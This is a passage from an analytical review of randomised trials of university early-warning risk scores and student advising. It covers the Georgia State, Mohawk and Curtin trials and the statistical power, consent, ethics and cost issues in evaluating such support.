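The Dutch trial tested whether counsellors do better with a risk score than without one, and the Indianapolis trial tested whether low-activity students do better when an adviser contacts them. Both results could be right if contact helps students but a score adds little for counsellors who already know whom to contact.

The setting could also explain part of the contrast. Teaching in Indianapolis was mostly remote that semester, so missing LMS activity was probably a better sign of trouble than usual, and an adviser's email may have replaced some of the contact students had lost. The emails also concerned a problem students could fix, since a student who has missed an assignment can often still hand in the next.

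Chance is another possible explanation, since a trial with 458 students can easily exaggerate an effect. Some later evidence points against this. In autumn 2024, Indiana University extended the emails and adviser alerts to the least active quarter of first-year students on all nine campuses. Unizin says that a regression discontinuity study found significantly fewer F grades among alerted students. These results are initial, and Unizin does not give the effect size. They also apply mainly to students near the cut-off, not to the least active ones.

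### Showing students their own predictions

A university can also give predictions directly to students. In a 2015 trial at a Dutch university of applied sciences, 276 of 556 first-year computing students got a weekly email with a link to a personal dashboard. The dashboard showed their predicted grade in an eight-week Java course, their predicted chance of passing, and their progress compared with the class.

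Access to the dashboard raised average quiz marks by 0.16 standard deviations, although the analysis included only students who had taken at least one quiz. Access did not detectably raise exam grades or the pass rate. The estimated effect on exam grades was 0.05 standard deviations, and the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.23 or more. Students who used the dashboard were more likely to pass than those who did not, but this difference disappeared when the researchers used the random assignment to account for who chose to open it.

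The predictions may have been part of the problem, because the researchers trained their model on the previous year's students, for whom the online exercises were compulsory. In the trial year the exercises were voluntary, so a student who skipped them was not necessarily in trouble. Students also lost interest quickly. Nearly 200 used the dashboard in the second week, but only about 75 a week used it from the fourth week on.

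The dashboard seemed to raise exam grades among software engineering students and lower them among game development students. With five specialisations to compare, this difference could be due to chance. Alternatively, a discouraging forecast may motivate students who care about programming and put off those who do not. The trial cannot separate the effect of the forecast from that of the progress charts beside it.

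### A few more meetings

The American iPASS programme (Integrated Planning and Advising for Student Success) paid colleges to adopt early alerts, risk scores and planning tools. *Using Technology to Redesign College Advising and Student Support* (Miller, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of an enhanced version with 8,011 students at three colleges. For two semesters, the treatment group was meant to receive more messages, earlier alerts and, in many cases, compulsory meetings with an adviser. The comparison group kept the standard version, so the trial did not test iPASS itself.

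The table shows the differences between the two groups, with 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| College | Extra adviser meetings in the first year | Still enrolled in the fourth semester | Credits earned over four semesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresno State | 1.9 | +2.9 points (−1.4 to 7.2) | +0.9 (−1.0 to 2.8) |
| Montgomery County | 0.4 | −1.1 points (−4.4 to 2.2) | −0.8 (−1.7 to 0.0) |
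| UNC Charlotte | 0.15 | −0.1 points (−2.6 to 2.4) | 0.0 (−1.2 to 1.2) |

At Montgomery County Community College in Pennsylvania, students in the treatment group received an average of 3.9 alerts in the first year, compared with 1.6 in the other group, but had only 0.4 more meetings. Advisers told the researchers that when many students had alerts, they had time to contact only those with several alerts or the greatest need.

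The programme may also have done harm at Montgomery. The college blocked students from registering for the next semester until they had attended the compulsory meeting. Enrolment in the third semester was 3.9 points lower in the treatment group (standard error 1.8). Miller and colleagues think some students responded to the block by not registering at all.

A trial at Mohawk College in Ontario had a more encouraging result with even less advising. Finnie, Fricker and colleagues (2017), in *Academic Advising*, randomly assigned 4,715 new students to three groups before the autumn 2015 term. The comparison group got one email about the advising service. The second group was invited to a group advising session before classes began, and the third to a one-to-one meeting. Students in these two groups got up to three email invitations, then a call from a student leader if they had not booked.

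| Mohawk students | One email | Invited to a group session | Invited to a one-to-one meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All: left by the second term | 16.0% | 13.5% | 14.6% |
| All: left within a year | 31.2% | 28.8% | 30.6% |
| Men: left by the second term | 18.8% | 14.8% | 14.4% |
| Men: left within a year | 35.7% | 30.8% | 31.4% |

Among all students, only the first-term effect of the group invitation was statistically significant, with an interval from about 0 to 5 points. The invitations seemed to help men but not women, and nobody has explained why.

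Only 15 to 22 per cent of invited students attended a session. Finnie and colleagues estimate that, if the invitation worked only through attendance, the group session cut first-term leaving by 25.7 percentage points among the men who attended. That would imply that 38 per cent of these men would have left without the session, twice the rate for men in the comparison group. Such a high rate is hard to believe for students keen enough to attend a session before term. The emails and calls may have encouraged some men who didn't attend to stay, or the true effect of the session may be smaller.

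### Intensive support without a risk score

The City University of New York's Accelerated Study in Associate Programs (ASAP) offers far more support and does not select students by risk score. Miller and colleagues report that students in the ASAP trial met their advisers 38 times in the first year, about 32 more times than the comparison group. The programme nearly doubled graduation rates, and a version at three Ohio colleges also led to large increases.

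Programmes with less frequent meetings have generally had smaller effects. Opening Doors, an earlier Ohio programme, expected students to see an adviser at least twice a semester and paid them $150 after the second meeting. It modestly increased registration but had no long-term effect.

The number of meetings was not assigned at random across these programmes, so comparing them cannot show that more meetings caused the gain. Finnie and colleagues note that comprehensive programmes like ASAP often also require full-time study, and often help with tuition, textbooks and bus fares. Any of these could account for part of the gain.

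ASAP shows that a college can greatly improve graduation rates without a predictive model, though a model might still be useful there. The programme is too intensive to take every student, so a good way of choosing participants could be more valuable than it would be for an email, which can go to everyone.

### Eleven universities and one success

The largest trial of advising with analytics is MAAPS (Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success), which began at 11 American public universities in 2016. At each university, the trial's independent evaluator randomly assigned students who had low incomes or were the first in their family to attend college. Students in the treatment group had advisers who planned degrees with them, watched for alerts and contacted them when something went wrong. Most of these advisers started with no more than 150 students each.

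Ithaka S+R evaluated the trial, and its final report, *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, gives results for 10,037 students after six years. In both groups, 70 per cent had graduated. The groups were large enough to rule out an average gain of more than about 2 percentage points. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helped to fund the trial, judged it well conducted, with few students lost from the sample.

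The exception was Georgia State University, which led the project. Its graduation rate was 68 per cent in the treatment group and 61 per cent in the comparison group, a gain of 7 points with an interval from about 1 to 13. If the programme had no effect at any of the 11 universities, the chance of a result this extreme, in either direction, at one or more of them would still be nearly one in five.

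Ithaka S+R also tested whether the effect was larger at Georgia State than elsewhere, and estimated that it was 8 points larger, with a standard error below 1 point. That standard error cannot be right, because a comparison with other universities cannot be more precise than the estimate for Georgia State alone, which has a standard error of 3 points. With a more realistic standard error of just over 3 points, the difference would still be statistically significant, but the evidence for it would be much weaker.

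The result is still worth taking seriously because Georgia State had run proactive advising for years, had better alert tools, and was the only university to continue the programme after the third year. At the other universities, the programme often failed to reach students as planned. Eight universities added the new adviser to the one students already had, and many students preferred to see their original adviser. A few universities had no working alert system for the first half of the programme. However, one other university, like Georgia State, made the new adviser the student's only one, and it had no significant gain.

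At Georgia State, almost all the improvement was among Black students, whose graduation rate was 70 per cent in the treatment group and 55 per cent in the comparison group. For other students, the rates were 69 and 68 per cent. Black students had an average of 23.3 contacts with advisers over four years, compared with 21.2 for other students. Ithaka S+R suggests that this additional advising may be why they benefited, but two extra contacts are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

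Early reports of MAAPS were more favourable. *Proactive Advising*, a page from the University Innovation Alliance, the group of universities that ran the trial, says that five campuses had positive results by autumn 2019, three of them statistically significant. After six years, only Georgia State had a significant positive effect on either main outcome. Some of the early gains may have been temporary or due to chance.

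### What advisers know that a score does not

Georgia State's comparison group also received proactive advising based on data, but it was less intensive. The 7-point gain is therefore mainly evidence for the effect of more and better advising, not of the risk score.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines what the advisers themselves contributed, using logs of 5,269 meetings between Georgia State's five MAAPS advisers and students in the treatment group. For each meeting, the adviser recorded interventions from a list of 20, such as correcting a timetable or sending the student to an instructor.

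Suppose an adviser sends only one of two students with identical records to a careers counsellor. If the adviser used only the records, and the counselling had no effect, the choice would be unrelated to which student later did better. Schechtman and colleagues found a statistically significant relationship between advisers' choices and students' later outcomes for five kinds of intervention, which made up about two-thirds of the interventions advisers recorded. The advisers' written comments often mentioned things a university database may lack, such as family circumstances, money worries and career plans.

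This test cannot show whether advisers chose well. A relationship with later results could appear because advisers knew more about the student, because the intervention worked, or both. Schechtman and colleagues prove that logs alone cannot establish that an adviser used private knowledge to choose an effective intervention. But their evidence makes it plausible that a university could copy Georgia State's software without getting Georgia State's results.

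Advisers also decide whether to use the score. At UNC Charlotte, an error in the iPASS model labelled some strong students as at risk. At Montgomery, the model used information that advisers could not change, such as students' postcodes. Wan (2019) reports in *Gates Foundation's College Advising Initiative Had Little Impact on Students* that this model flagged students who had high grades and were close to graduating. Advisers at both colleges told Miller and colleagues that they did not use the scores when communicating with students.

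Advisers in Indianapolis had also distrusted an earlier commercial model, and according to Unizin, they accepted the new score because they could understand it. If advisers ignore an accurate score, a simpler one that they use may help more, but no trial reviewed here compared the two directly.

### Separating the score from the support

None of the programmes that combined a risk score with extra support can isolate the effect of the score. The table lists what each trial compared.

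| Trial | What both groups could get | What only the treatment group got |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch counsellors | Ordinary counselling | Counselling informed by risk information |
| Indianapolis | Ordinary advising | Emails from advisers after a low activity score |
| iPASS | Advising with some analytics | More alerts, messages and compulsory meetings |
| MAAPS at Georgia State | Proactive advising with analytics | More intensive advising from specially trained staff |
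| ASAP | Ordinary college services | Frequent advising and other support |

To measure the value of a score for choosing students, a university would offer the same support and the same number of places under two rules. One rule would select students by risk score and the other by something else, such as a missed assignment, a teacher's referral or a lottery. Many students would get the same treatment under both rules, so only those whom the rules treat differently matter. If N is the number of students in the university and m is the number selected only by the score, then

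value of the score = (m / N) × (τ₁ − τ₂).

Here τ₁ is the average effect of the support on students selected only by the score, and τ₂ is its average effect on those selected only by the other rule.

Suppose a university has 1,000 students and 200 tutoring places. It could choose the 200 students with the highest risk scores or 200 who missed the first assignment, and 120 students are on both lists. Tutoring raises the chance of passing by 10 percentage points for everyone on the risk list, but by only 6 points for the 80 students who are only on the assignment list. Tutoring the risk list therefore produces 20 extra passes, and tutoring the assignment list produces 16.8. A trial that compared tutoring the risk list with no tutoring would show 20 extra passes, but only 3.2 of them would come from choosing students by risk score instead of by missed assignment.

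The university could run this test by randomly assigning whole departments to one rule or the other and comparing the results of all their students. Comparing only the students who got tutoring would be misleading, because the students chosen by risk score are those most likely to fail. Alternatively, the university could randomly offer tutoring to half of the students on just one list, which would estimate τ₁ and τ₂ directly.

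In either version, tutors should not see the scores, because knowing a student's risk might change how they teach. The university could separately test whether that knowledge helps by showing the scores to a random half of the tutors.

Mohawk's trial comes closest to this design because the college invited students at every level of risk. Finnie and colleagues used a predictive model to divide students into three groups of similar size by their risk of leaving. The group invitation reduced first-term leaving by 4.8 points in the high-risk third, 0.4 in the middle third and 2.0 in the low-risk third. On these figures, inviting only the high-risk third would have achieved two-thirds of the total benefit, twice as much as inviting a random third.

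The estimate for the high-risk third has an interval from about 0 to 10 points. Over the full year, the largest reduction among men was 9.8 points, in the low-risk third. HEQCO's *Academic Advising*, a summary from the Ontario agency that published the trial, quotes the researchers as saying that combining early outreach with the predictive model offers "a powerful opportunity". It also reports no clear or consistent pattern by risk group, so the trial is stronger evidence for the outreach than for using the model to decide who gets it.

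## Why randomised trials in live courses often give weak answers

In 2024 Curtin University randomly assigned flagged second- and third-year commerce students to different levels of support, but could not tell whether the support had helped. Ho and colleagues explained what went wrong in a review published in January 2026. Random assignment deals with selection bias, but a trial also needs enough students, support delivered as planned, and a record of what happened to every student. Trials at other universities have had the same problems.

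### The Curtin commerce trial

In the first semester, Curtin's ethics approval required students to opt in over the phone. The approval came late, many phone numbers were wrong, and many students did not answer calls from unknown numbers. The work was too much for two full-time staff, and the team hired casual staff in Week 4. Students' dislike of the "at-risk" label also reduced participation. The team ended up treating the semester as a rehearsal.

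For the second semester, the ethics approval let the team include students unless they opted out. Staff posted announcements on the LMS and texted 1,650 students. Eighteen opted out, nine of whom would have been eligible. In Week 4 the team randomly divided 901 flagged students into four groups of about 225. One group got no special contact, and the others were due light, medium or intensive support. The support began with a message that week and continued if the student missed or failed an assignment.

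The pass rate was 89 per cent in the comparison group, 90 per cent with light or medium support and 91 per cent with intensive support. None of the differences was statistically significant.

### How many students a trial needs

For two groups of equal size with pass rates p₀ and p₁, the number of students needed in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

The constant 7.85 gives the trial 80 per cent power, or an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Because the formula squares the gap between the pass rates, a trial needs roughly four times as many students to detect an effect half as large.

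| Rise in pass rate | Share of failures prevented | Students needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 89% to 91% | 18% | 3,500 |
| 89% to 92% | 27% | 1,500 |
| 89% to 94% | 45% | 480 |
| 89% to 96% | 64% | 220 |

With 225 students per group, Curtin's trial could reliably detect only a scheme that prevented nearly two-thirds of failures. If intensive support raises the pass rate by 2 percentage points, the trial had about a one in ten chance of finding a significant difference. A significant result would also have overstated the effect, because the estimate had to exceed about 5.5 points to be significant, almost three times the true effect.

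A gain of 2 percentage points could still be worthwhile, since it would mean 18 more passes a semester among 900 students. Curtin's texts cost 6.5 cents each, though designing and running the scheme took the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff.

Ho and colleagues suggest using fewer groups. With two groups of 450, a trial could detect a rise of about 5 points instead of 7. Choosing students at higher risk of failing could help more. If 40 per cent of them would otherwise fail, and the scheme prevented the same 18 per cent of failures, the pass rate would rise by 7.3 points. A trial would then need about 680 students per group. But a university may not have that many students at such high risk, and the scheme may not work as well for them.

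Data from before the trial can also reduce the number of students needed. If earlier marks or attendance explain 30 per cent of the variation in the outcome, adjusting for them cuts the required sample by 30 per cent. TASO assumed this figure for the trial of an app notification at the University of Staffordshire, and calculated that the trial could detect a rise in attendance as small as 6.1 points among flagged students. The background data actually explained only 6 per cent of the variation, and the published confidence interval implies that the trial could reliably detect only a rise of about 7.7 points or more.

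### Students whom the message could not affect

At Staffordshire, only 660 of the 2,277 students in the trial (29 per cent) ever fell below the attendance threshold, so the notification could not affect the rest.

If f is the share of students who are flagged and τ is the average effect on a flagged student, the average effect across all students is f × τ. At Staffordshire, where 29% of students were flagged, a 5-point effect on flagged students would shrink to about 1.5 points across all students. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an analysis of all students needs 1/0.29², or about 12, times as many students as an analysis of flagged students alone. Matching the power of an analysis of 660 flagged students would take about 7,900 students, which is about 3.5 times the 2,277 that Staffordshire assigned.

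Companies that test changes to websites face the same problem, because many users never reach the changed page. *Zero to Hero* (2021), a paper on such tests, gives a matching rule of thumb. If only 5 per cent of users could be affected, restricting the analysis to them reduces the variance of the estimated overall effect about twentyfold. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) adds that these users also tend to be more alike than users as a whole, which can reduce the variance further.

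Staffordshire's evaluators planned their main analysis around the 660 flagged students, but could not reproduce the university's list of them from the attendance data. If staff had applied the flagging threshold differently in the two groups, a comparison of flagged students would be biased. Comparing all the students assigned to each group would avoid that bias.

This protection makes the estimated effect on flagged students, whom the notification was meant to help, less precise despite the larger sample. The confidence interval for attendance is −1.6 to 3.2 points among all students and −3.6 to 7.1 points among flagged students. Dividing the first interval by 0.29 to convert it to an effect per flagged student gives −5.5 to 10.9 points, which is about 50% wider than the second.

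### Help that never arrives or reaches both groups

An effect also shrinks when some students in the support group get no help, or when some in the comparison group get the same help elsewhere. In both cases, f becomes the difference between the groups in the share of students helped.

| Helped in support group | Helped in comparison group | Difference, f | Students needed, relative to a perfect trial |
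|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 1 times |
| 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 50% | 20% | 0.3 | 11 times |
| 30% | 20% | 0.1 | 100 times |

At Curtin, late marks held up much of the planned support, and 33 of the 108 units released no marks before Week 11. Staff also could not tell who had read their emails, because many students had switched off read receipts.

Teachers and other university offices contacted some of the comparison group, and how much this matters depends on the question. If teachers would have contacted those students anyway, the trial correctly compares the scheme with usual practice, and a small difference means that the scheme adds little, not that contact in general is useless. The comparison becomes misleading if the trial itself changes what teachers do, for example because they make an extra effort for students they know are missing out.

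### Who agrees to take part

Asking students to opt in can shrink a trial much more than letting them opt out. Baker, McLennan and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Lessons learned from a multi-site RCT*. They planned to test an online careers resource for recent migrants at six Australian universities, but two of the universities dropped out before recruitment ended.

| Trial | How students joined | Eligible | Joined |
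|---|---|---|---|
| Curtin, second semester | Included unless they opted out | about 910 | 901 (99%) |
| Northumbria | Opted in at enrolment | 24,575 | 13,122 (53%) |
| Careers resource at four universities | Opted in after an invitation | 9,697 | 246 (2.5%) |

The careers trial had other handicaps, including rules at some universities against emailing eligible students directly and a lack of incentives. But its researchers had also asked to use an opt-out approach, which the lead university's ethics committee refused, saying that national guidelines do not treat it as a form of consent. Curtin's trial got approval for an opt-out approach in the same country, so the size of a trial can depend on which committee reviews it.

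If students consent before random assignment, low consent does not bias the comparison between groups, but it does limit which students the result applies to. TASO reports that 59 per cent of women and 51 per cent of men consented at Northumbria. Students who ignore a consent form are probably also more likely to ignore an email offering help, and this unrecorded difference may be more serious than the one between women and men.

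Seeking consent after assignment can bias the comparison if only one group has to give it. In Curtin's first semester, casual staff phoned students in the three support groups. If the trial had gone ahead with only the students who agreed, it would have compared students who had answered the phone with everyone assigned to the comparison group.

### Outcomes that go missing

One of Curtin's original aims was to see whether support led struggling students to withdraw before the fee deadline. The team discovered only at the end of the second semester that the records approved for the trial did not reliably show withdrawals. Students who withdrew had also disappeared from the LMS data. The team also had to drop 21 units because of missing or unresolved data, which removed 277 enrolments by 231 students. The final data covered 805 of the 901 students.

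The pass rates therefore describe only students who stayed enrolled and whose marks were available. Suppose each group of 225 lost 25 students, and 178 of the remaining 200 passed in the comparison group and 182 in the intensive group. If all the missing comparison students passed and none of the missing intensive students did, the true pass rates would be 90 per cent for the comparison group and 81 per cent for the intensive group. In the opposite case, they would be 79 and 92 per cent. The effect could then be anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 13, before allowing for chance. Neither extreme is likely, but the possible error is much larger than the observed 2-point difference.

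The team could have counted passes among all students assigned to a trial group if it had had complete final results, but it lacked the approvals and time to combine the necessary data. Curtin's trial with first-year students used the university's enrolment data to measure withdrawals, according to the Australian Centre for Student Equity and Success.

Surveys lose even more students. Only 41 of the 93 replies to Staffordshire's wellbeing survey came from the notification group, and fewer than ten of those 41 students had received a notification. In the careers trial, only 95 of the 246 volunteers completed the first survey, and the researchers stopped the trial because they expected to lose more. Surveys can measure things that aren't in any database, but an early-warning trial is safer if its main outcome comes from records that cover every student.

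### Whether a comparison group is fair

The main ethical objection to these trials is that a university that knows a student is struggling should not withhold help. Australian law adds to this concern by requiring universities to offer suitable support to students they identify as at risk. *Opportunities for Adaptive Experiments to Enable Continuous Improvement in Computer Science Education* (2023) accepts that concerns about unfairness to students are sometimes valid.

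Motz, Üner and colleagues (2023), who built a tool for classroom experiments, reply in *Terracotta* that teachers already experiment on students whenever they try something new. Students then run the same risk of getting something worse as in a trial, but nobody learns reliably whether the change worked. They still advise against giving any group a treatment known to be inferior, and say that a student who asks for help should always get it, even if this weakens the trial.

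Withholding extra help disadvantages a student only if the help works. Before a trial, nobody knows whether it does, and some well-meant schemes may do harm, as the compulsory advising meetings at Montgomery County Community College may have done. This argument is weaker when there is already good evidence that the help works. If several trials had found a form of tutoring effective, and the university could afford to give it to all flagged students, denying it to some of them would be hard to defend.

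Staff can be unsure whether help works and still reasonably guess that it does, in which case withholding it from a control group can be expected to reduce the number of passes. Suppose a university flags 1,000 students a year, of whom about 60 per cent pass. Staff think it equally likely that a call raises the pass rate by 4 points or lowers it by 2. On average, calling everyone would add 10 passes a year, so leaving out 500 students for one year would mean 5 fewer passes. If the university learned the true effect from the trial, it could then call everyone or nobody, which would add an average of 20 passes a year. Over the next four years, this would produce 40 more passes than calling everyone without a trial.

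A real trial is less reliable. With 500 students per group, it would identify the better policy about five times in six, and the gain over four years would fall to about 20 passes. With 50 per group, it would be right only 62 per cent of the time, and acting on the result would be worse than calling everyone. Any later benefit also goes to different students from those who went without help. A trial that is too small is therefore hard to justify, because some students miss possible help and the university learns very little.

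### A rehearsal and a later coin toss

Teams can avoid many of these problems by first running their rules on last year's records. At Curtin, this would have shown how many students each flag selected, how many marks arrived by Week 10, and how poor a predictor low early activity was for older students. Ho and colleagues recommend such checks, along with a pilot. This preparation takes staff time and may delay the trial by a term.

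If a computer randomly assigns each student when they are first flagged, everyone in the trial is eligible for the help, and the university does not need to work out later who belongs in the analysis. The computer can also balance the groups as students join, which would have prevented the uneven numbers of flagged students at Nottingham Trent.

The Staffordshire evaluators considered randomising students after they were flagged, but rejected this design because they thought that assigning students several times a term, at very short notice, would be complicated and error-prone. The design makes more sense when software assigns the students. But Curtin's trial used it and still gave a weak answer, so it removes only the dilution from students who are never flagged.

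### Pooling terms and universities

At 900 flagged students a semester, Curtin would need about eight semesters to fill two groups of 3,500. In practice it would take longer, because many students flagged in second year would be flagged again in third. Over four years, the staff, the courses and the scheme itself would probably change. The evaluators could compare the groups within each semester and average the results, but this would give the average effect of several versions of the scheme.

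Several universities together could reach 7,000 students in a single term, but the careers trial shows how difficult this can be. Each university had its own contracts, ethics procedures and data formats, and some could not agree to share data. Three of the original partners withdrew during redundancies and cuts. Baker and colleagues recommend a pilot at one university first, and at least three to six months of preparation for a project of that size.

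An early-warning trial could avoid some of these difficulties by using existing records instead of surveys, and MAAPS followed about 10,000 students at 11 universities. Its results also illustrate how a precise average across universities can hide the fact that a programme works at only one of them.

### Giving everyone the help eventually

A university can give all flagged students the same help and randomise only the timing. For example, it could email a random half in Week 3 and the rest in Week 7. Comparing the two groups' attendance in Weeks 4 to 6, before the second group is emailed, would show the email's effect. The trial would also test the complaint from staff and students at East Anglia that the university's messages came too late.

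From Week 7, however, the trial can only compare early help with late help. If late help works half as well, the difference in pass rates is half the full effect, and detecting it takes four times as many students. To measure the full effect on passing, a university must delay the second group's help until the next term, by which time some of those students may have failed or left.

Randomised encouragement is another way to avoid refusing anyone. All students can use a service such as tutoring, but a random half also get a personal invitation. If the invitation affects results only by getting students to attend, and puts nobody off, the effect on the students it persuades is

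(pass rate if invited − pass rate if not) / (share attending if invited − share attending if not).

Suppose the invitation raises attendance at tutoring from 10 to 30 per cent, and the pass rate from 60 to 62 per cent. The estimated effect of tutoring on the students persuaded to attend is 2 points divided by 0.2, or 10 points. Because the invitation changes attendance for only one student in five, the trial needs about 25 times as many students as one that could assign tutoring directly. It also can't measure the effect of tutoring on students who would never accept an invitation, who may be the ones the university worries about most.

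### Comparing versions of a message

A university that contacts every flagged student can randomise the wording, sender or timing. TASO recommends that universities keep testing such variations, including different thresholds for flagging students. These trials are cheap and rarely raise ethical objections. But like East Anglia's comparison of two emails, they cannot show whether any version is better than no contact, and the difference between two versions is usually smaller than the effect of either.

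Adaptive experiments try to reduce the number of students who get the worse version. The common method is Thompson sampling, which works as follows for two emails:

1. The computer starts with no preference between emails A and B.
2. After each batch of responses, it calculates a range of plausible opening rates for each email.
3. For the next student, it draws one rate at random from each range and sends the email with the higher draw.

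Suppose 8 of 20 students open email A and 5 of 20 open email B. With a uniform prior, the next student would have a more than 80 per cent chance of getting A, although chance alone would often produce such a gap. If the experiment ended with 900 students getting A and 100 getting B, the margin of error for the difference would be about two-thirds larger than with 500 in each group.

*Increasing Students' Engagement to Reminder Emails Through Multi-Armed Bandits* (Yanez and Rafferty, 2022) used an adaptive experiment to send instructors' weekly reminders. Yanez and Rafferty warn that the algorithm can favour one version even when the versions do not differ significantly. *Using Adaptive Experiments to Rapidly Help Students* (Zavaleta-Bernuy, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the same method with ordinary random assignment for homework reminders, but did not settle when each is more useful.

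Another difficulty for early-warning systems is that the algorithm learns only from outcomes that arrive quickly. It can send more students the email that gets opened most often, but it can't use pass rates to choose between emails, because they have all been sent by the time the university knows who passed.

### Assigning whole classes

When students share advice or teachers help everyone in the room, a university can assign whole classes instead of individuals. This reduces contamination, but students in the same class tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. If m flagged students in each class take part and ρ is the correlation between their results, the required number of students rises by a factor of

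1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With a correlation of 0.05, the trial needs 20 per cent more students if each class has five flagged students, and nearly two and a half times as many if each class has 30. If a trial has only three classes in each group, one excellent teacher can also produce an apparent effect.

Curtin's commerce students took several units at once, so randomising by unit would have given some students help in one subject but not another. Randomising by degree programme would avoid this, but few universities have enough similar programmes. Motz and colleagues quote the education researcher Robert Slavin's view that randomised experiments with entire classrooms can be "extremely difficult and expensive to do".

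### Tools for running trials inside an LMS

Experiments fell from 47 per cent of published education studies in 1983 to 20 per cent in 2020, according to Motz and colleagues. They built Terracotta, a free plug-in for the Canvas learning management system, to make experiments easier. It collects students' consent, randomly assigns them to different versions of an assignment, and exports the results without names. Teachers can see who has answered the consent question but not what they answered, so students need not worry about displeasing their teacher.

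The team tested the tool in a real course by having students alternate each week between taking quizzes and reading the answers to the same questions. Students did better in exams on material they had been quizzed on. Because each student experienced both conditions, none missed out, and differences between students affected the comparison less. Terracotta's *Considerations re: experiment design* recommends this arrangement. The arrangement is less suitable for early-warning trials because a conversation with an adviser in one week may still affect the student in the next.

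Terracotta can also schedule emails or Canvas messages with different texts for different experimental groups, which is close to what an early-warning trial needs. The American government gave Indiana University $2 million to develop Terracotta between 2021 and August 2026. The grant page, IES's *The Canvas+Terracotta LMS-Based Experimental Education Research Platform* (2021), lists parallel replications across many classes and sites among the project's aims, which would help with the shortage of students. *E-TRIALS*, by Schuetze and Zengilowski (2025), describes another free tool, which runs randomised trials within ASSISTments, an online learning platform.

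Terracotta's default settings could exclude the students an early-warning trial aims to study. It assigns students to a condition when they first open an experimental activity, and it treats those who do not answer the consent question as having declined. A student flagged for not logging in may not open the activity or answer the question. Researchers can instead enrol and assign all students in advance, if their ethics committee agrees. They would still need enrolment records for students who withdraw, and a separate log of phone calls and meetings outside the LMS.

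## Which uses of a risk list the evidence supports

Few universities will have a good trial of their own student support when they decide how to use a risk list. This matters more for some uses than others, because wrongly removing a student does far more damage than wrongly forecasting staff workload. The table starts with the use that needs the least evidence.

| Use | Is prediction enough? | Evidence of effect needed | Harm from a wrong flag | What to monitor |
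|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning staff numbers | Yes, if the scores are calibrated | None | Almost none | Forecast and actual numbers |
| Asking a student what is wrong | Nearly | Little, if staff can act on the answer | Embarrassment or annoyance | Reasons students give, complaints, waiting times |
| Sending cheap information | No | A small gain is plausible and harm is unlikely | Worry, or withdrawal by a student who would have passed | Passes and withdrawals among everyone contacted |
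| Rationing a service that works on average | No | An average gain among similar students | Someone who would gain more misses a place | Results of students with and without a place |
| Funding costly new support | No | A gain large enough to justify the cost, preferably from a trial | A wasted place | Cost per extra pass or graduate |
| Restricting or steering out a student | No | Strong evidence that these students do better as a result | A lost degree | Appeals, and what happens to the students afterwards |

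### Planning staff numbers

The sum of all students' risk scores is a forecast of how many will leave. If 1,200 students have an average score of 0.30, the forecast is that 360 will leave. If the scores are calibrated and students' outcomes are independent, the actual number should usually be within about 30 of that. Mistakes about individual students largely cancel out, and planners can use the total without seeing any names.

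A calibration error does not cancel out. If the true average risk is 0.27, the forecast will be 36 students too high, apart from chance variation. The university should therefore compare the forecast with the number of students who actually leave each department every year.

Flags can also help a team estimate its workload. If it expects 1,000 flags and 41 per cent of students answer the phone, as at Nottingham Trent, it needs time for 410 conversations. Whether the scheme is worth that time depends on its effect.

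### Asking a student what is wrong

A student who has stopped logging in may be ill, short of money or working from the textbook. Staff cannot tell which from a risk score, but the student can usually tell them. The first conversation only needs to establish the reason, so a university can reasonably start asking students before it knows whether these conversations raise pass rates.

However, outreach can help only if students respond and staff have support to offer. According to TASO, Sheffield Hallam's pilot suggested that students were unlikely to answer a call unless a text had told them to expect it. Wonkhe, a British higher education website, reports that staff at Northumbria said they needed more resources to meet the needs of the students the system identified. Universities should not contact far more students than their staff can help.

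The main harm from a mistaken question is probably stigma. Ho and colleagues report that response and participation greatly improved after Curtin reworded its messages because of complaints about the "at-risk" label. Curtin also switched to opt-out consent, which would have raised participation anyway, but rewording messages takes little effort. Ho and colleagues also note that many students from disadvantaged groups succeed without extra support, and warn that assuming they have a deficit can harm them. A message should therefore mention something the student did, such as missing a deadline, rather than their background.

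Some students resent the monitoring itself, as one did at Staffordshire. A university can at least tell students at enrolment which data it collects, who sees the data and what happens when a student is flagged.

Staff should record the reasons students give, because these can show that the university is offering the wrong service. They should also check who gets flagged. Wonkhe reports that 23 per cent of Black students at Staffordshire received a notification, compared with 40 per cent of students of mixed heritage. The difference may accurately reflect attendance, but it is worth comparing with later results because prediction errors can differ between groups.

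### Sending cheap information

*What works to support students at risk of failure*, a brief for managers from the Australian Centre for Student Equity and Success (ACSES), estimates that the emails and texts in Curtin's first-year scheme cost about A$10 per medium-risk student. The centre's guide for practitioners, *Promising Practices for Equity Practitioners* (2024), says the approach probably takes less than 15 minutes of staff time per student.

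The scheme's clear effect was on withdrawals before the fee deadline, so the break-even point depends on what a withdrawal is worth. If a message costs c, the unit's fee is F, a pass is worth V to the student, and q is the chance that a student who withdraws would have passed, the messages pay for themselves when the rise in the withdrawal rate exceeds

c / (F − qV).

The table uses two invented figures, a fee of A$2,000 and a value of A$4,000 for a pass. The calculation sets the student's gains against the university's A$10.

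| Chance that a student who withdraws would have passed | Average gain per withdrawal | Extra withdrawals needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | A$2,000 | 1 in 200 students contacted |
| 25% | A$1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 40% | A$400 | 1 in 40 |
| 50% | A$0 | Cannot break even |
| 60% | −A$400 | More withdrawals increase the loss |

What matters most is therefore q, which Curtin could estimate by checking how similar students in the comparison group did.

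The university itself, however, loses money if the messages work, because it pays the A$10 and also loses the A$2,000 fee. A university that judged the scheme by its budget would then stop sending them.

The cost may also be higher elsewhere. Curtin's trial with second- and third-year students took the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff for a semester, and about 676 students were due some support. If a full-time employee costs A$100,000 a year, that is about A$120 per student. That figure includes designing the scheme and cleaning the data, and a university would not have to repeat some of that work. At that cost, with q at 25 per cent, 12 in every 100 students contacted would have to withdraw because of the messages.

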